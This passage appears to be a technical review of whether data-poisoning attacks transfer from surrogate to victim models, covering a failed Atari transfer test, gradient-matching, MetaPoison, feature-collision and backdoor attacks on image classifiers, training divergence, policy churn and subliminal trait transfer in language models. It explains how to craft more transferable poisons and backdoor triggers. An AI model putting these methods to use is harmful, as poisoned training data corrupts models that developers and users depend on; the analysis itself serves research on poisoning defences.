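The poisons may still have affected the victims. In the earlier Breakout experiment, clean agents on average chose all four actions about equally often in the target state. If each clean agent divided its choices among the actions, something in the transfer test made each victim choose only one. But if each clean agent also chose only one action, and that action varied between agents, the victims may have behaved as they would have without poison. A comparison with an unpoisoned agent that had the same starting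 weights as the victim would have helped to settle this, but the paper reports none.

It also gives no game scores for these victims. Foley and colleagues warn that changing too much of the data can ruin an agent's training, and here they changed all of it. An agent that had failed to learn Breakout might well press one button all the time. The experiment would then show that the poison was destructive but provide little evidence about whether a milder poison could transfer.

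The results also omit the effect of the same poison on the agent that supplied the gradients. The successful Breakout attack with a watermark poisoned 5% of the data, and there is no reported white-box attack that poisoned 100%. If poisoning all the data also failed on the agent the poison was designed for, the failure would be due to the poison rather than to transfer. This seems unlikely given how well the smaller attacks worked, but one more row in the table could have ruled it out.

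### How much four failures can show

The paper does not report how many victims each row of the transfer table covers. Each row probably covers one, because the caption refers to "an agent" and every probability is exactly 0% or 100%. An average over several victims would give those values only if they all settled on the same wrong action.

Suppose there was one victim per row and that a transferred poison succeeds with probability p. The probability of four failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴. To find the highest p that is still compatible with the result at the usual 5% threshold, set

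(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so 1 − p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.473 and p ≈ 0.527.

Four failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 53%, with 95% one-sided confidence. If each row instead averaged over four victims, as in the watermark experiments, the 16 failures would lower that limit to 17%. Ten victims per row would lower it to 7%. Reaching 5% would require 59 victims with no successes.

These figures assume that the trials were independent. If Foley and colleagues used the same surrogate for all four rows, one badly matched surrogate could have caused every failure, and the success rate with other surrogates could be even higher.

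If transferred poisons worked 90% of the time, the chance of four failures would be only 1 in 10,000. So the poisons almost certainly lost much of their reliability when they moved to another agent, at least in this setting. But the test can't distinguish a useless poison from a moderately useful one. If the victims ignored the poison and each settled on one of the four actions at random, all four would miss the desired action 32% of the time, since (3/4)⁴ = 0.32. If the poison doubled each victim's chance of settling on the desired action to 50%, all four would still miss it 6% of the time.

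The four victims also settled on four different actions. Random choices would produce four different actions about 9% of the time, so this could easily be a coincidence, or each poison may have pushed its victim towards a particular wrong action. Training several new victims on each poison would show which. If one poison kept producing the same wrong action, it would have a consistent effect on other agents, though not the one the attacker wanted.

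Probabilities rounded to two decimal places can also hide partial transfer. Suppose a clean victim takes the desired action with probability 0.0001%, and the poison raises this to 0.004%. The desired action is now 40 times as likely and the adversarial loss has fallen from 13.8 to 10.1, but the table would still show 0.00%. First-order theory predicts that a surrogate's poison keeps some fraction of its white-box effect, which may be small. To measure that fraction, an experimenter would need to record the adversarial loss in both poisoned and clean victims.

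### Two guesses about the cause

Foley and colleagues find it "difficult to speculate" about why the attack failed, but they offer two possible reasons. One is that the surrogate and the victim were not at exactly the same stage of training. The other is that the two agents probably started from different random weights.

Training stage could matter because an agent early in training may not yet have learned to follow the ball, while a later version may be refining its aim. The same screen would then produce different training gradients in the two networks, and the gradient towards the attacker's chosen action would also differ.

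Different starting weights could have the same effect even if both agents played equally well, because two networks can give the same action probabilities on ordinary screens while using their individual weights in different ways.

Foley and colleagues did not test either explanation. They write only that the surrogate was "likely" to have had different starting weights, so the second difference may not have been present. The two explanations are also hard to separate in online learning. Agents with different starting weights take different actions and collect different data, so one may have learned much more than the other after the same number of updates.

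Experiments that changed one factor at a time could at least partly separate them. To test the effect of training stage, an attacker could use a copy of the victim from a fixed number of updates earlier, which would share the victim's starting weights and most of its history. If poisons made on a copy one update old failed, even a slight lag would be enough to prevent transfer. If poisons made on a copy hundreds of updates old still worked, training stage would be a poor explanation for the failure.

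To test the effect of starting weights, the attacker could train a surrogate from different weights and compute poisons from the saved version whose score is closest to the victim's. As a check, a surrogate with the victim's exact current parameters should reproduce the white-box result. The reported test is unlike any of these experiments because both factors may have differed at once, by unknown amounts.

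PPO's clip on ρ, the ratio of new to old action probabilities, is another possible cause, which Foley and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the attacker feeds the victim's records to the surrogate. Then ρ is the surrogate's probability for a recorded action divided by the victim's. A record adds nothing to the gradient of the policy loss if its advantage is positive and ρ is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and ρ is below 0.8. The attacker would be matching the gradient of only the remaining records, while the victim learned from nearly all of them.

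An attacker could avoid this problem by using the surrogate's probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The paper doesn't specify how the researchers calculated the surrogate's training loss, or whether the surrogate learned from the victim's data or played its own games. Anyone repeating the test would have to make these choices, which might affect the result.

### Using several surrogates

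Foley and colleagues suggest computing the poison on an ensemble of many surrogates so that it works "for any agent, not just a specific agent". The attacker would look for pixel changes that align the training and adversarial gradients in all the surrogates, hoping the same changes would also align them in an agent the attacker had never seen. Attackers already use ensembles against image classifiers, but Foley and colleagues did not try one on Atari agents.

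The first-order theory gives an idea of how much an ensemble could help. Consider the adversarial loss after the next training update, and take its gradient with respect to the pixels the attacker can change. Each agent has its own gradient of this kind. Suppose these gradients all have the same length and the cosine between any two agents' gradients is c. If the attacker follows the average gradient of N surrogates, its cosine with the victim's gradient is

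c√N / √(1 + (N − 1)c).

This is also the share of the white-box gain that transfers if the total length of the attacker's change is limited. With c = 0.1, one surrogate gives 10% of the gain and ten surrogates give 23%. Adding surrogates helps because averaging cancels their individual peculiarities, but each one helps less than the last. The share can never exceed √c, which is 32% here, because averaging can't remove the victim's peculiarities.

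If c is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of surrogates, because an ensemble can only strengthen what the agents' gradients already have in common. An attack that fails with one surrogate could therefore still succeed with ten, but only if different agents' gradients agree to some extent.

The method would also take a lot of computation, because the attacker must train every surrogate on the game and compute gradients through all of them for each batch the victim collects. If training stage matters, the ensemble needs to include agents at the victim's current stage, and the attacker may not know what stage that is. The attacker could include surrogates at many stages, but they might have less in common with each other, which would lower c.

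### Later work

Foley and colleagues posted their paper in January 2022 and last revised it that July. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of their transfer test or a direct follow-up, with or without an ensemble. The finding that these poisons do not transfer between Atari agents is still based on four results in one game.

The closest later work is *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. It applies gradient matching to agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The attacker first searches for a world model that makes fairly accurate predictions but would lead the agent to plan badly, then alters the recorded next states in part of the training data so that training moves the victim's world model towards the harmful one. The attack greatly reduced agents' performance on simulated control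 tasks.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training loss and starting weights. Knowing the starting weights is realistic because developers often take a published model and continue training it on their own data. Anyone can download the same model, which removes one of the two differences Foley and colleagues suspected. The paper also tests a grey-box attacker who does not know the victim's exact parameters or the task it will be used for. It reports initial evidence of transfer between different encoders, the networks that compress images before the world model uses them.

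This differs from the Atari test in both the attacker's goal and the training data. The attacker here wants to lower the agent's overall return, which many different errors can do, whereas Foley and colleagues' attacker needs the agent to take one particular action in one particular situation. The training data are a fixed set of recordings, so the attacker can finish the poison before training starts, without having to adjust it as the agent's policy changes.

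## Experiments on image classifiers

In the Atari test, the surrogate and the victim may have differed in several ways at once. With image classifiers, the training set is fixed, so a researcher can change the starting weights, the image processing or the architecture while keeping everything else the same.

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The attacker usually alters 500 of them, a poisoning rate of 1%, so that the victim gives one particular test image a chosen wrong label. The attack succeeds only if the victim gives the image exactly that label.

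### New starting weights

Geiping and colleagues made poisons by gradient matching on one trained ResNet-18. They made a poisoned dataset for each of ten random pairs of target image and wrong label, then trained eight new ResNet-18s (the victims) from random weights on each dataset. With 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16/255, 90% of the attacks succeeded. The attacker knew the victims' architecture but not their starting weights or the order of their training images.

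These victim models were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, a common practice among developers. Without cropping and flipping, all 80 attacks succeeded, so new starting weights did not weaken the attack in that setting. The method also worked on ImageNet, where altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255 fooled new ResNet-18s 80% of the time.

Later work found that success varies widely between attacks, which such averages don't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, reran gradient matching on 100 pictures of planes, trying all nine wrong labels for each and training eight new networks per attack. They call their attacker white-box because it knows the training data, architecture and training procedure, but it doesn't know the victims' starting weights, so it is a grey-box attacker. The average success rate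 was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17% worked on fewer than 40% of the networks.

To predict which images would be hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they labelled each test image correctly throughout training. Images that nearly every network got right from early on were the hardest to attack. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently recognised and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistently recognised. Some of the successes in the second group may not be due to poison, since clean networks already give some of these images the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label from a later part of their analysis for this reason.

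An attack with a high average success rate can still fail repeatedly on one badly chosen target, so an experiment with a single target is weak evidence of how well the attack works.

### Random crops and flips

Cropping and flipping images, which are forms of data augmentation, weakened the poisons far more than new starting weights did. Geiping and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victims augmented their data and the attacker had not allowed for it. A poison is a pattern fitted to exact pixel positions, so shifting the image by a few pixels changes the gradient it produces.

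The remedy is to augment the images while making the poison. At each step of the search, the attacker randomly shifts, crops and perhaps flips every poisoned image, calculates how well the gradients match, and backpropagates the result through the crop to the original pixels. The search then tends to find patterns that work under many different crops. This restored the success rate to 91%.

An ensemble of eight surrogates without this step reached 79%. The paper's table lists the victims in that run as not augmenting their data, but the table's caption describes the ensemble as another way to overcome augmentation, so the entry may be a misprint. If the entry is correct, the ensemble did worse than a single surrogate under the same conditions.

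How much success a poison loses also depends on how the attacker makes it. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) made poisons on 24 networks at once, without data augmentation, and their success fell only slightly when the victims used augmentation. Changes in the victims' learning rate and batch size also did little to reduce it.

### A different architecture

Poisons are less reliable when the victim has a different architecture from the surrogate. Geiping and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, three common image classifiers, at the tighter bound of ε = 8/255. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 worked on 45% of new ResNet-18s, 36% of MobileNetV2s and 8% of VGG11s.

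*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to backdoor triggers. The attacker wants the victim to give a chosen label to any image of a certain class that carries a small colourful patch. The patch never appears in the training data. The poisons are slight changes to other images, so they still have to work through the victim's gradients. Success is the share of patched images that get the attacker's label.

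The table shows the success rates (%) from both studies. Both attackers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, but the rates are not directly comparable because the attackers had different aims and Souri and colleagues used a bound of 16/255.

| Attack | Surrogates | ResNet-18 victims | MobileNetV2 victims | VGG11 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Geiping and colleagues | Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
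| Geiping and colleagues | Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |
| Souri and colleagues | One ResNet-18 | 85 | 29 | 32 |
| Souri and colleagues | Four networks, none with the victim's architecture | 63 | 42 | 55 |
| Souri and colleagues | Six networks, some with the victim's architecture | 68 | 67 | 85 |

Making the poisons with four ResNet-18s instead of one raised their success against other ResNet-18s but not against VGG11. This fits the first-order theory of ensembles, since adding copies of one architecture cannot give the poisons what they need to affect VGG11. The mixed ensemble raised success on VGG11 to 35%, but it included two VGG11s, so this result doesn't show transfer to an unknown architecture.

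The fifth row is a better test of that. Souri and colleagues left the victim's architecture out of the ensemble, and the attack still succeeded 42 to 63% of the time. Against MobileNetV2 and VGG11, it succeeded much more often than an attack using a single ResNet-18, even though the attacker had refined the single-surrogate poisons further by repeatedly retraining the surrogate on them.

It is hard to predict which architecture will make the best surrogate. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, poisons made on VGG11 worked 57% of the time on ResNet-18, while those made on ResNet-18 worked only 32% of the time on VGG11. Huang and colleagues found the opposite with networks from the same two families, where poisons transferred much better from ResNet20 to VGG13 than from VGG13 to ResNet20. They suggest that VGG13 was a poor surrogate because it lacked batch normalization, a step that rescales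 the values passing between layers. The two studies used different attacks as well as different networks, so either difference could explain the reversal.

Both Huang and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues also tested their poisons on Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on images a customer uploads. They did not know its architecture or training procedure. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target images. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

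Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to make poisons meant to cause the service to label a picture of an otter as a Labrador retriever. They uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to the service and trained five models on it. All five ranked the false label among their five most likely answers, but only one ranked it first. This took a perturbation bound of 32/255, four times the bound in the first three rows of the table. The test shows that poisons can have some effect on an unknown system, but one target and five models give only a rough idea of how often an attack would succeed.

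Recent papers report attacks that lose much less of their effectiveness between architectures, though these attacks rely less on faint pixel patterns. *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), for example, describes an attacker who supplies a distilled dataset, a small set of synthetic images that replaces a much larger training set. This dataset also teaches the victim a hidden second task. The attacker makes the images by matching the path that a ResNet-18's parameters take during training, but the attack also worked very well on DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt, three quite different networks. However, victims of this attack learn mostly from data that the attacker made, whereas the usual poisoner slightly alters 1% of someone else's dataset.

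*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 whose success hardly depended on the surrogate model. Using a different architecture or optimiser for the surrogate changed the success rate by at most 3.28%, and by less than 1% in 18 of 25 configurations. As the title suggests, the attack optimises which class the trigger should turn each image into. That choice probably depends much less on a network's exact weights than a pattern of pixel changes does.

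### Poisons tied to one feature extractor

In an older type of attack on transfer learning, a poison can depend almost completely on one network. In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained network, freezes all but its last layer and trains a new last layer for a new task. The frozen part, called a feature extractor, turns an image x into a list of numbers, φ(x), and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of these numbers.

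In a feature-collision attack, which *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, the attacker takes an image b from the class that the victim should wrongly choose and looks for an altered image x that minimizes

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target image and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's. The second keeps the poison looking like b, so that a human would still give it b's label. When the developer trains the last layer, the boundary shifts to put the poison in b's class, and the target goes with it because its features are almost the same.

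Suppose images have two pixels and the extractor adds them. The target is (6, 2), with a feature of 8, and b is (2, 4), with a feature of 6. Raising each pixel of b by 1 gives the poison (3, 5), whose feature is also 8, so it collides with the target. Now suppose the victim's extractor subtracts the second pixel from the first. The target's feature is 4, while b and the poison both have a feature of −2, so the attacker's change has not brought the poison any closer to the target.

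Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make poisons less dependent on a particular feature extractor. Their convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, and none of them has to coincide with it. They prove that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label also gives it to the target. For example, if two poisons have features of 2 and 6 and the target has a feature of 4, the target lies between them. Another extractor might give the poisons 1 and 7 and the target 5. The attack would still work because the target is still between the poisons, although neither is close to it.

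Zhu and colleagues also made the poisons on several extractors at once and randomly switched off parts of those networks during the search. They report success rates of over 50% on unknown networks when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Bullseye Polytope, a later version of the attack, is designed to place the target at the centre of the poisons.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers had tested poisoning attacks under conditions too different to compare, and introduced a common benchmark. The benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 random combinations of target and source images, and lets it change each pixel value by at most 8/255. In the transfer-learning part, the developer starts with a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images from a separate collection, CIFAR-10. Of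 these 2,500 images, 25 are poisoned.

In the white-box test, the attacker has the victim's extractor, a ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the attacker uses the same poisons on victims with extractors it has never seen, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. A second version uses TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. There, the attacker's network is VGG16 and the unseen networks are ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. The table gives the success rates in percent.

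| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

Bullseye Polytope lost about nine-tenths of its success in both versions. On CIFAR-10, some of the remaining success was probably due to chance. Victim models of this kind trained on clean data misclassify about 23% of images, and if those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would appear about 2.5% of the time without any poison. TinyImageNet has far more classes, so chance can't explain much of the 10.5% success rate there.

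The black-box victims differ from the attacker's network in both architecture and weights. The benchmark does not include a second ResNet-18 extractor with different weights, so it can't show how much of the drop in attack success came from each difference. The attacker also has only one surrogate and a perturbation bound less than a third of the 25.5/255 that Zhu and colleagues used, which helps explain why the convex polytope attack did so much worse than in their own tests.

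Making poisons on an ensemble of several architectures recovered much of the loss. When the attacker could poison 250 images, the ensemble raised the black-box success of feature-collision poisons from 17% to 69% but lowered their white-box success from 93% to 79%. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not list the architectures in the ensemble, so it may have included the victims' own.

Feature collision also works less well when the victim trains from scratch, because the feature extractor changes during training. Geiping and colleagues replaced gradient matching in their own attack with the feature-collision objective. On new ResNet-18s, this version succeeded 1.25% of the time, compared with 3.75% for Bullseye Polytope and 90% for gradient matching. On a six-layer network with a bound of 32/255, feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 79%, so the problem is worse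 in deeper networks or under tighter bounds.

In the benchmark's own test of training from scratch, gradient matching was the only one of six attacks on CIFAR-10 with an average success rate above 3%. It succeeded on 45% of ResNet-18s, 25% of MobileNetV2s and 8% of VGG11s. Geiping and colleagues report a success rate 11 percentage points higher for MobileNetV2 on the same benchmark, but with 100 trials each, chance could account for the difference.

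### Surrogates at different stages of training

MetaPoison is the closest counterpart in image classification to using surrogates at many stages of an agent's training. Huang and colleagues observed that poisons made on a single network overfit to its weights at a single epoch (pass through the training data) and did not have the intended effect on newly initialised networks.

Their solution was to give the 24 networks different random starting weights and to stagger their training, so that the first had trained for one epoch, the second for two and so on. To improve the poisons, the attacker

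1. trains a copy of each network for two steps on data that include the current poisons;
2. measures how far each copy is from giving the target the attacker's label;
3. averages this loss over all 24 copies and changes the poisons to reduce it;
4. trains the original networks for one more clean epoch, restarting any that have reached the end from new random weights.

After 60 rounds, the attacker has tested the poisons on networks at every stage from nearly untrained to well trained. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 40 to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes.

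Huang and colleagues tested parts of the design separately. Poisons made on one network were ineffective, and success rose with the size of the ensemble until it levelled off at around 24 networks. Restarting networks from new weights mattered less. Over 100 victims, success was 60% with restarts and 51% without, though even without restarts the ensemble contained 24 different sets of starting weights. Each added network brought both new starting weights and a new training stage, so these tests do not show which of the two explains why poisons made on one network failed.

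An attacker does not always need such an ensemble. Geiping and colleagues succeeded with gradient matching using a single, fully trained surrogate. They also tried stopping the surrogate's training early. At ε = 16/255, a surrogate trained for 20 epochs could be enough to attack victims trained for 40. At 8/255, success increased the longer the surrogate trained. An attacker who can change the images less therefore seems to need a surrogate closer to the fully trained victim.

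Training a surrogate on the poisoned data also makes it a better model of the victim. Souri and colleagues retrained their surrogate four times while making the poison, which raised the success rate on new ResNet-18s from 63% to 85% on CIFAR-10. Using four surrogates without retraining gave 75%, and combining both methods gave 88%. On ImageNet, retraining a surrogate twice raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

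*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes small experiments with handwritten digits in which the attacker builds poisoned images from a surrogate network's gradients to lower the victim's overall accuracy. The damage was still substantial after five epochs, but its size again depended on the surrogate's state.

All these methods take more computation than using a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues needed about six hours on one graphics processor to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet for a ResNet-18 would take more than 500 processor-days with MetaPoison and less than four processor-hours with gradient matching. In their own comparison on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded on 90% of ResNet-18s and MetaPoison on 42.5%, although Huang and colleagues had tuned MetaPoison for different limits on the changes to the images.

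### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Different starting weights alone do not prevent gradient-based poisons from transferring between image classifiers. If different starting weights caused the Atari failure, something particular to reinforcement learning must have made them matter more. A difference in training stage does not prevent transfer by itself either, because every image victim that trains from scratch spends most of its training at a different stage from the surrogate.

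One likely reason is how long the poison stays in use. Geiping and colleagues' victim models were trained on each poisoned image in all 40 epochs, so a poison that did nothing early on could still work in the last epochs, when the victims most resembled the trained surrogate. PPO uses each batch only briefly, so a poison that doesn't suit the agent at that moment can't take effect later.

Small effects can also build up when the data are fixed. In one attack that Huang and colleagues tracked, two training steps on the poison were never enough, on average, to make the surrogates mislabel the target, but victims trained on the same poison from start to finish often mislabeled it. In PPO, a single poison doesn't have time to build up its effect in this way.

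Image attackers also benefit from fixed labels. Geiping and colleagues altered only images that already had the label they wanted the target to receive. When Souri and colleagues chose images to poison from all ten classes, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 42%. An attacker who cannot change actions or rewards lacks this control over a PPO agent's records.

Differences between the surrogate's and the victim's training data seem less serious, at least when they are random. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained victims on a random half of the poisoned dataset, and all five attacks succeeded. When the surrogate had also trained on only part of the data, four of five attacks succeeded. But these samples came from one collection of images, whereas two agents can gather data that differ systematically.

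The image results also make four failures in a row less surprising. Gradient matching worked on only 45% of new ResNet-18s at ε = 8/255, the bound in the Atari test. Four independent attacks with that success rate would all fail 9% of the time. Against a hard target, where each attack succeeds only 20% of the time, all four would fail 41% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the Atari attacker altered all of the training data and the image attacker only 1%.

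## Measurements of how starting weights and training stage differ between runs

Foley and colleagues guessed that their poisons failed on a second agent because it was at a different stage of training from the surrogate or had started from different random weights. Researchers have measured, for other purposes, how far two runs of the same program diverge and how fast one agent changes. These measurements can show whether either difference is big enough to be a plausible cause, but not whether it made the Atari poisons fail, because none of the studies compares the gradients an attacker would use to make a poison.

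### Runs that differ only in their random numbers

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, with identical settings and different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms.

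Changing the seed changes several sources of randomness at once. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated them by training DQN agents on Breakout, the game Foley and colleagues used for their transfer test. With every random choice fixed, five runs gave exactly the same results. The researchers then varied one source of randomness at a time, training five agents for each.

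| What varied between runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Which stored records the agent drew for each update | 132.8 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Random repeats of the agent's last action by the game | 29.0 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 44% |

Different starting weights produced the widest spread, but it was not significantly wider than the spread from exploratory actions, and each group had only five agents.

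The agents in the rounding-error group behaved identically for tens of thousands of steps, until the errors became large enough to change an action. From then on the agents saw different screens, stored different records and learned from different data, which led to more differences in their actions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. In the five-square game, for example, two agents in S2 might have Q-values that differ by only a thousandth, so that one moves up and records a visit to S1, while the other moves down and records a visit to S3, one step from the reward.

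*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) seems to contradict the result for starting weights. Bjorck et al. trained agents to control simulated robots from images, on five tasks where scores vary a lot between runs. They made ten combinations of starting weights and early experience and trained two agents from each, making all other random choices independently for each agent. The correlation between the two agents' scores was close to zero, although the scores should have been similar if the starting weights determined how well an agent learned.

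The two studies are compatible. Different starting weights are enough to make two runs diverge, but runs with the same starting weights can also diverge when other random choices differ. A surrogate that has the victim's starting weights but gathers its own data may therefore still diverge from the victim. The score is a crude measure of this divergence, since two agents with different scores might still respond similarly to a poison.

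Bjorck and colleagues traced much of this variation between runs to a few runs that failed early and never recovered. Small changes to the networks and the training algorithm cut the average standard deviation to less than a third of its original value.

### Agents that learn from the same data

An attacker who sees the victim's data can prevent the cascade by training the surrogate on the same data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) set up this situation without an attacker. They trained two agents with Double DQN, a variant of DQN. Only one of them, the active agent, generated training data by playing, but both learned from the same batches in the same order. They differed only in their starting weights.

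After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 Atari games. Two agents that chose at random would disagree 75% of the time in a game with four actions and 94% of the time in a game with 18. The passive agent generally played much worse than the active one.

This is the best evidence that different starting weights could make a surrogate ineffective, because the data were identical. The two networks tended to agree on the values of the actions the active agent usually took, but agreed less about other actions, which were rarer in the data. Foley and colleagues' attack on Seaquest tried to induce actions that clean agents rarely took in the target state, so it may have depended on the part of the network where two agents agree least.

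The performance gap shrank as the agents shared more layers of their networks, and it disappeared when the passive agent learned only its last layer. It also disappeared when half of the passive agent's training data came from its own play. A surrogate that an attacker trains this way learns to play well, but it no longer learns from the same data as the victim.

Agents that score equally well can behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Scores were high, but the agents' action probabilities differed greatly in the states they visited. In one task, three agents had to make a simulated cheetah run from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. An attacker who picks the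 surrogate whose score is closest to the victim's may therefore get one with a very different policy.

Hussing and colleagues also made runs more alike by having agents act more randomly wherever two estimates of the Q-values disagree. This cut the divergence between policies about a hundredfold with little loss of score. If differences in policy prevent transfer, poisons should transfer better between agents trained this way, and an experiment could test this directly.

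Neural networks that don't gather their own data can also diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, but the same changes had much less effect later. Yet poisons often transfer between image classifiers with different starting weights, so a large distance between two networks' parameters is not enough to explain the Atari failure.

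### How quickly an agent's preferred actions change

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single training update changes the action an agent gives the highest Q-value. Across 15 Atari games, one update changed that action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. In an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median guess was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the action in 10% of states.

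These numbers give a rough idea of how soon a lagging surrogate would disagree with the victim. If every update permanently changed the preferred action in a random 6% of states, a surrogate k updates behind would agree with the victim in 0.94ᵏ of states, which is less than half when k is 12. But many changes reverse or affect the same states again. For R2D2, the disagreement levelled off, generally at 20% to 60% of states depending on the game, and copies 100 updates apart differed little more than copies 20 updates apart.

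A simple curve that starts at 6% and levels off at a limit M is

d(k) = M[1 − (1 − 0.06/M)ᵏ].

The table shows the disagreement this formula gives for three limits in the measured range. The values between the first update and the limit are estimates.

| Lag in updates | If changes were permanent | Limit of 20% | Limit of 40% | Limit of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
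| 10 | 46% | 19% | 32% | 39% |
| 20 | 71% | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

If PPO splits a batch into four parts and goes through them four times, it makes 16 updates before collecting new data. At R2D2's rates, a surrogate 16 updates behind the victim would disagree with it in 20% to 49% of states, so a small difference in training stage could matter. If this disagreement is what stops poisons from transferring, their success should fall quickly over the first 20 updates of lag and then change little up to 100.

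These rates may not apply to PPO. In Double DQN and R2D2, a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values can switch the preferred action, whereas PPO's action probabilities can change smoothly. But Schaul and colleagues found comparable churn in a preliminary experiment with an actor-critic agent, which, like PPO, learns a policy alongside its value estimates. The churn fell to zero as they reduced the step size to zero.

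Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found clear churn in PPO on simulated robot tasks. PPO's clip does not limit how much an update changes the policy on states outside the current batch. They also explain how churn can build up in agents that learn both a policy and Q-values. Unintended changes in the Q-values distort the next policy update, and the changed policy then distorts the Q-values.

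Counting changes in the preferred action also overstates how much the churn matters. In Catch, a toy game with a paddle and a falling ball, Schaul and colleagues found that late in training most changes happened in states where the choice of action made no difference. A poison aimed at a state where the choice matters might still work after a longer lag.

Churn also remained high when Schaul and colleagues trained agents on data from a fixed policy, so a surrogate at the wrong training stage could be a problem in offline reinforcement learning too. Replacing deep learning with a linear model on top of frozen features reduced churn the most. Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy updates in a network where every update can affect every state.

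### A trait that passes through unrelated data

Research on language models also suggests that starting weights matter. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. The researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's numbers, and the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

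Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same trained base model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes their experiment showing the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits. The teacher learns to recognise digits, while the student starts with the same weights and learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still learns to recognise digits, even though it never trained on images of them.

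A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why shared weights help. Suppose both models start from θ₀ and the teacher takes a small step εΔ, where Δ is the direction that reduces its own loss. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the model's outputs for some input. The teacher's outputs change by about εJΔ. If the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first gradient step is in the direction εJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is

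εΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ε‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is.

For example, let J = (1, 2) and Δ = (3, −1). Then JΔ = 1, the student's step is ε(1, 2), and its dot product with Δ is ε. Now suppose a student with different weights has the same outputs as the original teacher, but its J is (−1, 1). Its step is ε(−1, 1), and the dot product is −4ε, so this student moves away from the trait while learning from the same data.

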